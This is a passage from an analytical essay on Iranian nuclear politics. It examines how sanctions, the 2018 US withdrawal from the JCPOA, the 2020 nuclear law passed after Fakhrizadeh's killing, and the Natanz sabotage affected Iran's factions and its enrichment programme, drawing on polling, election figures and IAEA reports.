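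Sanctions then lowered living standards considerably. The Security Council tightened its sanctions in June 2010. From the end of 2011 the United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and in July 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, and its currency lost more than half its value.

Iran's 2013 presidential campaign is the best evidence that pressure helped the advocates of restraint. Rouhani told voters that it was good for centrifuges to spin, but that people's lives had to run too. Saeed Jalili, then the hardline nuclear negotiator, ran on resistance to the West and won about 11 percent of the vote. In a televised debate, Ali Akbar Velayati, a conservative who advised Khamenei on foreign policy, attacked Jalili for failing to get results. Such a dispute between two of Khamenei's own men would be expected if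 pressure had divided the hardline coalition.

Even so, Rouhani won only slightly more than half the vote, and sanctions were not the only reason he won. Voters also blamed Ahmadinejad for inflation and resented the repression of protests after the 2009 election. The conservative vote was split among several candidates, while the leading reformist withdrew in Rouhani's favour. With different candidates, the election might have gone to a second round and perhaps produced another president, even under the same sanctions.

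Rouhani was also an insider who had represented Khamenei on Iran's Supreme National Security Council for more than twenty years. But he did not control nuclear policy before the election, and as president he still needed Khamenei's consent. Khamenei had already allowed secret contacts with American officials in Oman while Ahmadinejad was president, so he was exploring a deal before Rouhani was elected.

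Sanctions alone do not easily explain Iran's restraint in 2013, because its nuclear programme grew while they were in force. Iran had about 8,500 centrifuges in its main enrichment plant in mid-2010 and about 19,000 in all by late 2013. It had also begun enriching uranium to 20 percent, which is much closer to weapons grade than reactor fuel is. Until 2013, the pressure led to more enrichment and no lasting limit.

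The American position changed too. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment. In the Oman talks, American officials indicated they might accept a small, closely inspected enrichment programme, and the interim agreement of November 2013 said that a final settlement would include one. In return for modest sanctions relief, Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, agreed to dilute or convert its 20 percent uranium, and stopped adding centrifuges. Khamenei, who had called for "heroic flexibility" that September, could say that Iran had kept its right to enrich. An expert group at a Marine Corps University workshop in January 2012 had suggested that Iran might stop only if it was under a credible threat of force or had a way to save face (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich).

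In Putnam's terms, sanctions enlarged Iran's win-set by making the lack of a deal more painful, and the concession on enrichment enlarged America's. It is uncertain whether either change would have been enough alone. But Iran had offered limits in return for some enrichment in 2005, when it was under far less pressure, and heavy pressure without that concession brought no deal between 2010 and 2012, which suggests that accepting enrichment was necessary. Sanctions probably explain why Khamenei let Rouhani negotiate, and why so many Iranians wanted him to. Rouhani's success did not last because it depended on continued sanctions relief, which the United States ended in 2018.

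### Do coalitions that want foreign trade give up the bomb?

The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that nuclear policy depends on how a ruling coalition plans to stay in power, which could explain both cases. Leaders who rely on exports, foreign investment and access to international banks have reason to avoid a nuclear programme, since it frightens investors and invites sanctions. Leaders who rely on protected industries, the military and nationalist feeling lose less from isolation and may benefit from it. Foreign pressure should therefore work when the first kind of coalition is in power, but it may help the second kind when that coalition is in power.

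Jentleson and Whytock think Libya fits Solingen's argument, and it broadly does. The same officials wanted foreign investment and wanted to give up the weapons programme. But Qaddafi kept buying centrifuges for five years after he sided with them in 1998, so a coalition that wants trade may still keep a weapons programme if it fears attack. Iran fits less well. Rouhani's supporters wanted trade and favoured limits, as Solingen would predict, but they had to share power with Khamenei and the IRGC, and they never proposed giving up enrichment.

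South Korea and Taiwan are useful checks because both built their economies on exports and both tried to develop nuclear weapons. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret programme in the early 1970s, during an export boom, after the United States had withdrawn some of its troops. Washington threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, and in 1976 Park cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. Taiwan yielded to American pressure in the 1970s, tried again, and closed its research reactor in 1988 after one of its nuclear scientists defected to the United States.

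The Hoover Institution lists both among the governments that abandoned their plans when Washington pressed them hard. Their export-minded coalitions did not prevent the programmes from starting, but may have made them easier to stop. This effect is difficult to separate from that of military dependence, because the United States was each country's protector as well as its most important customer. It could threaten to withdraw protection that both governments needed more than a bomb. It gave Libya and Iran no such protection, so it could only offer to stop punishing them.

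## The US exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018

In July 2015 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) replaced their 2013 interim agreement with the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed to enrich uranium no higher than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and stop enriching at the underground Fordow plant. In return, the other side lifted most nuclear sanctions. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Hardliners won Iran's next two national elections, but the polls and voting figures make it less clear that the US exit helped them.

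### Who decided nuclear policy

Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader since 1989, commanded the armed forces and had the final say on the nuclear programme. The IRGC answered only to him, and the president and parliament had no control over it (Alemzadeh 2024, *IRGC and Terrorism-Related Sanctions*). The president managed the economy and day-to-day diplomacy, and took most of the blame when either went badly. Parliament passed laws and the budget, but the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers whom Khamenei appointed directly or indirectly, could reject its laws. The Council also decided who could stand for election. In 2013 it barred Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president who wanted better relations with the West, and he then backed Rouhani, according to Al-Monitor.

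Most Iranian hardliners belonged to a faction called the Principlists, named for their professed belief in the principles of the 1979 revolution. Their opponents were Rouhani's pragmatists, who wanted foreign trade and a calmer foreign policy, and the reformists, who also wanted more political freedom. The pragmatists and reformists usually voted together.

### What Rouhani had staked

Rouhani and his allies had invested "the whole of their political capital" in the deal, according to Crisis Group's *Trump's unintended allies in Iran* (2018). His foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had negotiated it. Khamenei was more careful. Trita Parsi, a supporter of the deal, recounts in *Iran* (The New York Review of Books) that Khamenei at first rejected secret talks in 2011 because he thought the Americans would break their word. Ali Akbar Salehi, then foreign minister, replied that Iran would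 lose nothing by trying, because if the Americans cheated, Iranians would see that their government had been willing to negotiate. Khamenei agreed but told him to be vigilant. If the deal failed, Khamenei, unlike Rouhani, could therefore claim to have been right.

At first the deal helped both Iran's economy and Rouhani. The economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani, writing for Project Syndicate in 2021, reports that the economy grew 13 percent in 2016 and 7 percent in 2017. Rouhani's coalition gained seats in parliament in 2016, and in 2017 he won a second term with 57 percent of the vote against Ebrahim Raisi, a Principlist cleric.

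But the recovery reached few poor people. Salehi-Isfahani calculates that it raised real spending per person by 15.6 percent among the richest fifth of Iranians, while spending among the poorest fifth fell by 4.9 percent. Protests over living standards spread across the country in the winter of 2017–18. An article in The Conversation, written just after the American exit, argued that Rouhani had already failed to keep his main promises, and that the reformists were losing many supporters when they joined hardliners in calling for a crackdown on the protests.

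### The year of waiting and the first breaches

American sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018, and foreign companies left. Inflation rose from around 10 percent in 2017 to above 30 percent. Oil production fell to 1.95 million barrels a day in August 2020 (Eqbali 2025, *Iran vows its oil exports are not stoppable after US sanctions*). Salehi-Isfahani found that rural living standards dropped by 15 percent in 2018–19 while those in and around Tehran held steady.

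Rouhani tried to save what he could of the deal by negotiating with the Europeans, which hardliners mocked as "beggars' diplomacy". The chairman of the assembly that chooses the Supreme Leader publicly demanded that he apologise for how he had negotiated. Rouhani also began to sound more like his critics. In July 2018 he warned Trump that war with Iran would be the mother of all wars, and hinted that if Iran could not export oil, its neighbours might not be able to either. Qassem Soleimani, who led the IRGC's foreign operations, wrote to praise him for the remark about oil. The Christian Science Monitor's *Has US misread the Iranian street?* reported that when Trump offered to meet without preconditions, Tehran refused and called the United States "totally unreliable".

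Iran's nuclear policy changed more slowly than its rhetoric. According to *Iranian Public Opinion, At the Start of the Biden Administration* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2021), Iran kept to the deal for a full year, hoping that the Europeans would find a way to trade with it. Little trade followed, because European companies feared American penalties. In May 2019 Iran abandoned the cap on its uranium stockpile, and in July it enriched above 3.67 percent. That autumn it dropped the limits on centrifuge research, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. Gallagher and her co-authors describe all these steps as easy to reverse if the US returned to the deal.

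Rouhani's own government broke the deal's limits, so the US exit changed the behaviour of advocates of restraint before it removed them from office. They broke the limits gradually to get the deal back, whereas many hardliners had never wanted it.

### What Iranians told pollsters

The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM), the university research centre where Gallagher works, has polled Iranians by telephone since 2014. The figures below come from CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion at the Start of the Biden Administration* (2021). Those for approval of the deal combine "strongly" and "somewhat" approve, and those for favourable views of each politician combine "very" and "somewhat" favourable.

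| Percent | Aug 2015 | Jan 2018 | Aug 2019 | Oct 2020 | Feb 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the JCPOA | 76 | 55 | 46 | 44 | 51 |
| Favourable to Rouhani | 89 | 66 | 42 | 37 | 36 |
| Favourable to Zarif | 89 | 68 | 67 | 56 | 61 |
| Favourable to Raisi | – | 54 | 64 | 77 | 75 |

Approval of the deal had fallen by about 20 points before the United States left, and fell by only about 11 more in the next three years. This supports the view that the moderates were already in trouble. But Washington had some part in the earlier fall. From 2016 onwards, foreign companies held back because they did not know what the next American president would do, and Trump spent 2017 threatening to leave. The prospect of new sanctions also contributed to a record fall in Iran's currency.

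Zarif's ratings are harder to reconcile with the usual account. No Iranian was more closely identified with the deal, yet he was almost as popular in August 2019 as before the exit, while Rouhani had lost a third of his support. When pollsters asked Rouhani's critics in 2021 why they disliked him, the most common answers were the economy, dishonesty or broken promises, and incompetence. People who liked Raisi, who by then headed the judiciary, mostly mentioned his work there and his campaign against corruption. Few answers about either man were obviously connected to the United States.

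Most Iranians did not mainly blame foreigners for their poverty. The share who thought sanctions had hurt the economy more than mismanagement and corruption rose only from 32 percent in January 2018 to 38 percent in May 2019. In June 2017, just after Rouhani's landslide, 62 percent wanted a president who would stand up for Iran's rights rather than look for common ground. In February 2021, 60 percent did. The public seems to have turned against Rouhani without becoming much more hawkish.

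Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026) compared surveys from 2005 and 2020 and found that the share of Iranians with a great deal of confidence in the armed forces rose from 21 to 70 percent, while confidence in parliament and the civilian government barely rose. Sanctions may have contributed, but the same period also included the war against Islamic State and the American killing of Soleimani in January 2020.

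### Elections that most voters skipped

Hardliners won 220 of the 290 seats in Iran's February 2020 parliamentary election, including all 30 in Tehran, according to 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site with a reporter there. Turnout was 42.5 percent, down from almost 62 percent in 2016, and only a quarter of Tehran's voters took part. The Guardian Council had disqualified thousands of candidates, including dozens of sitting members. Three months before the election, the government had raised petrol prices sharply, and security forces had killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. Iranians who had voted for Rouhani to get a less repressive government had good reason to stay home, whatever they thought of Trump.

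The presidential election of June 2021 was even less open. Schifrin and Rogin reported in *Iranians decry, boycott election tipped in hard-liners' favor by supreme leader* that the Guardian Council approved seven of almost 600 applicants, and that three of the seven withdrew, leaving four on the ballot. The council barred Ali Larijani, a conservative former speaker of parliament who had supported the deal, and the hardline former president Ahmadinejad. Raisi won. Turnout was 48.8 percent, or about 42 percent excluding blank and spoiled ballots, according to the Quincy Institute's *How U.S. Sanctions Helped Raisi Win Iran's Election*.

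Raisi's vote rose only from about 16 million in 2017 to about 18 million in 2021. Rouhani had won more than 23 million votes in 2017, and the hardliners won in 2021 mainly because most of those voters did not vote again.

Raisi might have won even without the Council's disqualifications. In the February poll, before the Council had barred anyone, 28 percent of respondents named him as their choice for president, far more than named anyone else, and Larijani was unpopular. But 74 percent in the same poll said they would definitely or probably vote. Many of them evidently decided not to, and a credible opponent might have persuaded some of them to vote.

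Sanctions probably hurt Rouhani's allies by damaging the economy, and Rouhani could no longer say that his policy had ended the sanctions. They are much less likely to have caused the disqualifications. The Council had barred prominent moderates before, when American policy was quite different, and it answered to Khamenei rather than to public opinion. Khamenei may have wanted a reliable president in place before his own succession came up. The US exit made it easier for him to exclude the moderates, because they had so little left to show their voters.

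### Did sanctions enrich the Revolutionary Guards?

Rouhani called those who profited from Iran's isolation "merchants of sanctions", and many writers say that the IRGC is the largest of them. The claim is plausible because someone else gets the contracts of foreign companies that leave, and trade that can no longer be done legally goes to those who are best at smuggling.

The strongest evidence concerns oil. *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Extend Control Over Tehran's Oil Exports, Sources Say* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by The Algemeiner, cites six specialists who said that the Guards controlled up to half of Iran's oil exports, compared with about 20 percent three years earlier. Some had seen intelligence documents and others had tracked ships, but all were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish the exact share. Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, said that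 the state oil company's staff knew about oil, while the Guards "were much, much better at smuggling". The government had begun giving the Guards oil instead of cash around 2013, during the previous round of sanctions.

However, this growth came between about 2021 and 2024, well after sanctions returned. Raisi's government was friendlier to the IRGC than Rouhani's had been, and exports were recovering anyway, with Iran's oil earnings rising from an estimated $16 billion in 2020 to $53 billion in 2023. The hardliners' election victory may have helped the Guards' oil business as much as the sanctions did.

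Contracts are weaker evidence, because the IRGC was winning them long before 2018. In June 2019 the US Treasury, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, said that the IRGC's construction arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, held ten oil and petrochemical projects worth $22 billion, four times the IRGC's official budget. The Treasury was justifying sanctions, and its figure does not show how many of the contracts came after the exit. Rouhani had complained in June 2017, while sanctions were still lifted, that part of the economy had gone to "a government that is armed with guns". Ghaffari, writing for an Iranian-American advocacy group, argues that the exit ended Rouhani's attempt to limit this. The Stanford Iranian Studies Program reports that barter accounted for 32 percent of oil exports in Iran's 2025–26 budget. China supplies goods and services in return for the oil, and contractors with ties to the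 IRGC receive a disproportionate share of what China supplies.

Iran's published budgets suggest that the military as a whole did not gain from the US exit, at least in the first two years. Rome (2023), in *Arming the Revolution*, found that defence spending, adjusted for inflation, grew by 24 percent between 2015 and 2017, while the deal was in force, and fell by 22 percent between 2017 and 2019, as US sanctions returned. But the IRGC's share of defence spending rose from 23 percent in 2013 to 28 percent in 2021. Between 2019 and 2021 its resources grew by 17 percent, while defence spending as a whole grew by 2.4 percent.

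Press reports can overstate the IRGC's budget in dollars. Defense News' *Iran more than doubles Revolutionary Guard's budget in FY22 bill* reported that Raisi had proposed 930 trillion rials for the IRGC, which it converted to $22 billion. It used an official exchange rate that the government kept for a few purposes, such as importing wheat. At the average market rate that Rome gives for 2021, the sum is about $3.5 billion.

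Share prices provide a more direct test of whether sanctions enriched hardliners. Draca, Garred and colleagues (2022), in *On Target?*, studied companies on the Tehran exchange that belonged to the IRGC or to Setad, a conglomerate under Khamenei's control. If sanctions had enriched these owners overall, the companies' shares should have fallen on news that sanctions might end. Instead, the breakthrough in Geneva in November 2013 added 3.8 percentage points to their returns in two days, worth about $465 million, and they gained more than unconnected companies did. They also lost more when Trump was elected. But share prices do not reflect smuggling profits, so the study covers only the owners' legal business.

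Alemzadeh's account fits most of this evidence. Individual Guards and their patrons profit from evading sanctions, but the IRGC's ordinary companies need foreign parts and partners, so sanctions hurt them too. In the 2022 talks, Iran dropped its demand that Washington remove the IRGC from its list of terrorist organisations and asked instead for rules that would let foreigners trade with the companies' domestic partners. The IRGC would have had little use for such rules if it simply gained from isolation. Still, it seems to have ended up with more power over its civilian rivals, because it handled a larger share of a poorer economy.

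### What people predicted in 2017 and 2018

Critics of the exit predicted that it would help conservatives in Iranian elections. Parsi wrote before it happened that ending the deal would put them in a good position to win parliament in 2020. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group wrote in June 2018 that sanctions would be felt in the elections of both 2020 and 2021, and that Trump had lifted the hardliners' fortunes "for years to come". Both were right about who would win, but public anger at America apparently mattered less than they expected.

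The more dramatic forecasts were less accurate. Parsi thought it would take years, perhaps decades, before anyone in the Iranian elite dared to suggest an accommodation with Washington, but Raisi's own government was negotiating over the JCPOA within months of taking office. The prediction in the title of Brookings' *The End of the Iran Deal Spells the End of Iranian Moderates* was also wrong. After Raisi died in a helicopter crash in 2024, the Guardian Council let Masoud Pezeshkian, a reformist who wanted talks with the West, stand for president. Only 24 million of 61 million eligible Iranians voted in the first round, according to Azimi's *Iran Elections Record Low Turnout Shows Even Regime Loyalists Are Unhappy*. Turnout rose to about half in the second round, and Pezeshkian beat Saeed Jalili, a hardline former negotiator who had also lost in 2013.

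Pezeshkian's 2024 election victory shows that the US exit did not permanently destroy political support for restraint. It is weaker evidence that supporters of restraint had power, since Khamenei still decided nuclear policy and had allowed a reformist to run, apparently in part to bring voters back to the polls.

Trump predicted on 8 May 2018 that Iran's leaders would eventually want a new and lasting deal. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, then listed twelve demands, including an end to all uranium enrichment and to support for armed groups abroad. Iran had accepted none of them by the time Trump left office in January 2021, and it was enriching more uranium than in May 2018.

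### The broken promise and the new threat

In 2018, the United States broke an agreement that Iran was keeping and threatened severe economic harm unless Iran conceded more. Either action could have hurt Rouhani, but most accounts treat them together.

Comparison with 2013 suggests that the broken promise did more damage than the sanctions did. Iranians were also suffering badly from sanctions in 2013, but that helped Rouhani because he could say that a deal would end the suffering. By 2018 he had already made the deal, and any Iranian who recommended further limits had to explain why the Americans would keep their side next time. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the broken promise, because Pompeo's demands also went far beyond what the Obama administration had asked for.

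Polling about the other countries in the deal is cleaner evidence, because those countries had made no threats and had only failed to deliver trade. In January 2018, 60 percent of Iranians were at least somewhat confident that these countries would meet their obligations, but by October 2019 only 30 percent were. Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021 provides another test, because the sanctions stayed in place while the chance of an American return to the deal improved. Approval of the JCPOA rose by seven points between October and February, and confidence in the other countries recovered to 43 percent. Rouhani did not gain support from this, and Raisi's support barely fell.

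*Who rallies round the flag?* (Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap, 2025) offers some evidence about political activists. It uses nearly two million tweets from over 1,000 Iranian influencers to track attitudes towards the government, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*. The paper estimates that reformists became more supportive after the US exit, and again when Washington imposed sanctions on Zarif in July 2019. When Washington listed the IRGC as a terrorist organisation in April 2019, a hostile act that broke no promise to Iran, only conservatives, who already identified with the IRGC, rallied. Twitter influencers are hardly typical Iranians, though, and those who wanted to overthrow the government did not rally after any of the three measures.

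The US commitment to the deal was weak from the start. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The U.S. Abandonment of the JCPOA*, notes that Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty because he knew it would fail. In Putnam's terms, he had avoided ratification, and the people whose consent he had not sought took power eighteen months later. In February 2021, 69 percent of Iranians opposed any talks with Washington until it rejoined the deal and met its obligations. Iran's negotiators went further and asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden had no legal means of giving.

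## The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Iran's nuclear law of 2020

Within days of the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a nuclear law that President Rouhani opposed. The law bound him by the time Iran asked Biden for a guarantee. This case is the closest precedent for the fear that sabotaging a country's programme will make the country more committed to it.

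### From Natanz to the vote in parliament

In early July 2020 an explosion and fire damaged an assembly plant for advanced centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, where the Stuxnet computer worm had wrecked centrifuges a decade earlier. Iran's nuclear agency said it knew the cause but would not reveal it for security reasons. According to the Arms Control Association, an Iranian news outlet linked to the Supreme National Security Council called the explosion "a deliberate attack". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) described growing circumstantial evidence that Israel and the United States were involved.

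On 2 November, the day before the American presidential election, members of parliament put forward a bill to expand the nuclear programme. It would also restrict inspections unless other countries lifted their sanctions. Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Propose ‘Strategic’ Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020) lists the grievances the members cited, including the sanctions, the killing of Soleimani and the sabotage at Natanz.

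Attackers shot and killed Fakhrizadeh outside Tehran on 27 November. He was a brigadier general in the IRGC and had founded Iran's military nuclear programme two decades earlier. Iranian officials blamed Israel. Two days later, the bill's supporters had added his death to their grievances (Tasnim, *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions*, 2020). At the funeral, the defence minister promised to continue Fakhrizadeh's work "with more speed and more power", AP reported.

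Parliament passed the bill on 1 December, and members chanted "Death to America! Death to Israel!" Of the 260 members present, 251 voted for it, and most of the few who publicly opposed it thought it too mild. Rouhani objected the next day that it would damage diplomacy. His vice-president, Eshagh Jahangiri, wrote to the head of the Guardian Council, arguing that nuclear decisions belonged to the Supreme National Security Council. The president sits on that council with ministers, military commanders, the heads of parliament and the judiciary, and Khamenei's representatives.

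Even Heshmatollah Falahatpisheh, a conservative former chairman of parliament's national security committee, complained of "a factional spirit behind this bill", according to Iran International's *Iran's Diplomatic Path Kept Open as Guardian Council Faults Draft Nuclear Bill*. But the Guardian Council objected only to the deadline for lifting sanctions. Parliament extended it from one month to two, and the Council approved the bill the same day. Euronews (2020) explained that Rouhani could not veto it because the speaker of parliament can sign a law if the president refuses.

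### What the law required

The table compares the law's main demands with what inspectors reported about six months later. The demands come from the translation in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, and the inspectors' findings come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The IR-2m and IR-6 are advanced centrifuges that enrich uranium faster than Iran's basic model.

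| The law's demand | Situation in late May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Enrich to 20 percent at once, and store at least 120 kg a year | Began on 4 January; stockpile of 62.8 kg |
| Raise output of enriched uranium by at least 500 kg a month | About 336 kg in three months at the main plant |
| Start using 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months | Six groups installed, three of them running |
| Start using 164 IR-6 centrifuges within three months, and 1,000 within a year | One group of 164 running |
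| Open a uranium metal factory at Isfahan within five months | Equipment ready, no uranium introduced |
| End extra inspections after two months unless oil and banking sanctions are gone | Ended on 23 February |

In another translation, in The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*, monthly output rises *to* 500 kilograms rather than *by* 500. Iran fell far short of both figures, but it produced 20 percent enriched uranium faster than the law required.

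The extra inspections were those beyond Iran's basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA. They included inspections under the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places where a country has not declared any nuclear work. The law made the president and his officials responsible for carrying it out, and made refusing or obstructing it a crime. If other countries lifted every sanction on Iran, including those over its military and human rights record, the government was to report to parliament, whose committees would assess the report.

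### How much the killing changed

The bill of 2 November already contained the 120 kilograms, the 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, the metal factory and the threat to inspections. Most of the later changes that can be traced concern timing. The first version gave other governments three months to lift sanctions, the version parliament passed after the killing gave them one, and the final law gave them two. The changes also gave the nuclear agency a year, instead of about four months, to install the 1,000 IR-6 machines.

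Henry Rome's *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*, published by the Washington Institute, cites a legislative history by parliament's research centre that dates work on the law to June 2020. If that is right, work began before both the explosion at Natanz and the killing. Hardliners had won the parliamentary election in February and had the votes to pass such a bill. Rome thinks some Iranian leaders wanted the law to press whoever won the American election into rejoining the JCPOA quickly, and that the killing sped up its approval. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* also says the killing probably sped up the legislation.

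The bill's quick passage mattered because Biden was seven weeks from taking office and had promised to return to the deal. Without the killing, Rouhani might have delayed the bill until talks began, or persuaded the Guardian Council that parliament had exceeded its powers. The Council heard that argument in December and ignored it. It might have ignored it even without the killing, but few Iranian politicians would have wanted to defend foreign inspectors in the week of Fakhrizadeh's funeral.

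Khamenei could have stopped the law whatever parliament wanted. Zarif, still foreign minister, described a meeting that he and Khamenei had held with Rouhani and the head of the nuclear agency in an interview with Khamenei's website. According to one IranWire article, Zarif said Khamenei had ordered parliament to pass the bill. According to another, Khamenei told them only that the law "must be carried out". The second version shows that Khamenei chose to keep the law, but not whether he wanted it beforehand.

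Iran's official explanation, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), mentions the killing and the sabotage at Natanz. But it names the American withdrawal from the JCPOA as the root cause, and describes the new nuclear steps as reversible if the other parties fully removed their sanctions. Iran addressed it to foreign governments for bargaining purposes, so it is weak evidence of motive. Still, the bill's history supports the emphasis on the American withdrawal. The killing probably explains why the law passed quickly and met weak opposition, but little of what it contained.

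### The law in the Vienna talks

Zarif said in December 2020 that the government did not like the law but had "no other option" than to carry it out. Enrichment to 20 percent began within weeks. The government got around the law's limits on inspections by agreeing with the IAEA in February 2021 that the agency's cameras would keep recording for three months, and that inspectors could see the recordings only if sanctions were lifted under a new deal. Parliament voted against this arrangement, according to Iran International's *Iran’s Parliament Rejects Fresh Nuclear Co-operation Agreement With IAEA*, but it went ahead, evidently because Khamenei allowed it.

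Talks on restoring the JCPOA opened in Vienna in April. By June, Abbas Araghchi, Iran's chief negotiator, said that a deal was "closer than ever". In July, after Raisi's election, Rouhani, who had three weeks left in office, told his cabinet that Araghchi could finish the deal that day if he had the authority, and that sanctions would have been lifted in March if parliament had not passed the law.

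Rouhani's spokesman, Ali Rabiei, was more specific. In Axios' *Iran's Security Council rejects draft nuclear deal with U.S., spokesman says* (2021), he said the government had finished negotiating a draft that would lift most sanctions, but a committee of the Supreme National Security Council had found it incompatible with the law. The committee's finding is plausible if the law is read literally, because the JCPOA had lifted mainly nuclear sanctions, while the law referred to removing all sanctions.

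Iran International's *Iran Security Council Spokesman Highlights Divisions Over Nuclear Talks* reports that the Council's spokesman denied Rabiei's version and said the committee had examined important issues that the talks had left unresolved. Khamenei instead blamed the Americans, who he said wanted a clause committing Iran to negotiate on other matters later. Rouhani's date of March is odd because the Vienna talks had not started by then. He was also leaving office with a ruined economy and had reason to blame parliament. Araghchi had said before the election that Iran's policies were "unchanging, irrespective of different administrations", which fits better with Khamenei making the decision than with parliament making it.

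Hardliners argued that the law had helped the negotiators. Iran International's *Hardliners Hit Back At Rouhani, Blame Him For Failure Of Nuclear Talks* reports that one of them, Mohammadi, claimed Rouhani's team had no other leverage in Vienna. This is the familiar argument that constraints at home can strengthen a negotiator's position abroad. It may be partly right, since the Americans did offer to lift most sanctions after the law took effect. But even before parliament voted on the law, Biden had promised to rejoin the deal.

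Schelling's house buyer gained from his bet because he could not cancel it, but Khamenei could have set the nuclear law aside at any time. The law therefore constrained Rouhani much more than it constrained Iran. Rome reaches a similar conclusion from later events. Both Rouhani's and Raisi's governments ignored parts of the law and expanded the programme in ways it did not require, so it is hard to treat the law as the main cause of either government's nuclear policy.

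However, Rome probably understates how much the law was used against opponents in domestic arguments. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Zarif criticised it for blocking Biden's return to the JCPOA, and Masoud Pezeshkian, the reformist who won, intended to review and amend it. Khamenei then defended the law in front of parliament, with Pezeshkian present. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Zarif Softens Critique of ‘Strategic’ Law After Khamenei Endorsement*, Zarif afterwards called the law binding and described his earlier criticism as "personal". Nearly four years after the killing, a newly elected government that wanted talks still could not openly oppose the law.

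### The second attack on Natanz and 60 percent enrichment

On 11 April 2021, days after the Vienna talks began, another attack cut the main and emergency power to the underground enrichment hall at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, which declined to comment. Two days later Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it began on 17 April. Sixty percent is a short technical step from the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer.

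This is much clearer evidence that sabotage can provoke escalation. The government cited the law's mention of uranium "above 20%" for peaceful purposes, but the law set no specific level or deadline for it. Iran may also have wanted a stronger position in the Vienna talks, and it might have gone to 60 percent later without the attack, but its decision to do so two days after the attack is hard to explain as a coincidence.

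Rouhani's government, which had opposed the order to enrich to 20 percent, now defended enriching to 60 percent. Sabotage therefore helped hardliners defeat the advocates of restraint, and it also gave those advocates their own reason to escalate while they were trying to negotiate limits and needed to avoid looking weak.

### Time gained and inspections lost

Both attacks on Natanz did real damage. Iranian officials said the 2020 explosion had delayed production of advanced centrifuges by several months, while some outside experts estimated one or two years. Inspectors' later counts suggest that production was at least slow, with a group of 110 IR-6 centrifuges running at Iran's pilot plant in November 2020 and 164 the following May. But AP's *Blasts at Natanz site batter but don't break Iran nuclear pursuits* pointed out that the explosion probably did not slow the growth of the uranium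 stockpile, because older machines in another hall were producing most of it.

The 2021 attack did slow that growth. A diplomat cited in *Iran Fails to Explain Uranium Traces Found at Several Sites* (Murphy, 2021) said Iran had been running 35 to 37 groups of centrifuges in the main plant before the attack. In late May it was running 20. The stockpile had grown by about 525 kilograms between early November and mid-February, but it grew by only 273 in the next three months. At the earlier pace Iran would have added roughly 200 kilograms more, so by late May it had lost about six weeks of production to the attack. The loss would have kept growing until Iran repaired the plant.

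Iran still ended this period with a more advanced programme. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), published two weeks before Fakhrizadeh's death, put the enriched uranium stockpile at 2,443 kilograms, none of it enriched above 4.5 percent. By 22 May 2021 the agency's estimate was 3,241 kilograms, including 62.8 kilograms at 20 percent and 2.4 kilograms at 60 percent. Fakhrizadeh's death had no obvious effect on these figures, but they would not reflect any damage it did to Iran's ability to design a weapon.

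In November 2020 inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily and were monitoring the manufacture of centrifuge parts. After 23 February 2021 they could no longer make daily visits on request, check how many centrifuge rotors Iran was making, or use the Additional Protocol to visit undeclared sites. A senior diplomat quoted in Daily Sabah's *Iran's enriched uranium 16x over its limit* thought the damage to inspections was limited, because access to declared sites had not fallen much and the stockpile estimate was still accurate to within a few percentage points.

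That reassurance did not extend to the centrifuge workshops. The 2020 sabotage was meant to slow the production of advanced centrifuges, and the IAEA could no longer verify how many Iran was making. Part of this loss of monitoring might have happened without any sabotage, since the bill of early November already threatened inspections. The arrangement that kept the cameras recording expired on 24 June 2021, six days after Raisi's election.

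## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel never publicly admitted the sabotage of 2020 and 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly, and in February 2026 they did so again on a much larger scale. Both attacks came while Iran had a president who wanted a deal with the West and its diplomats were in talks with Washington.

### The Twelve-Day War and the inspectors

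In the spring of 2025, Iran and the United States were arguing about uranium enrichment. According to *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025), Iran offered to enrich uranium for its Arab neighbours under their oversight and the IAEA's. The United States replied that Iran should stop enriching on its own soil and take fuel from a regional consortium.

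Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. On 22 June American forces struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israeli strikes killed hundreds of Iranian soldiers and civilians, according to Iran International, and Iranian counterattacks killed 33 people in Israel.

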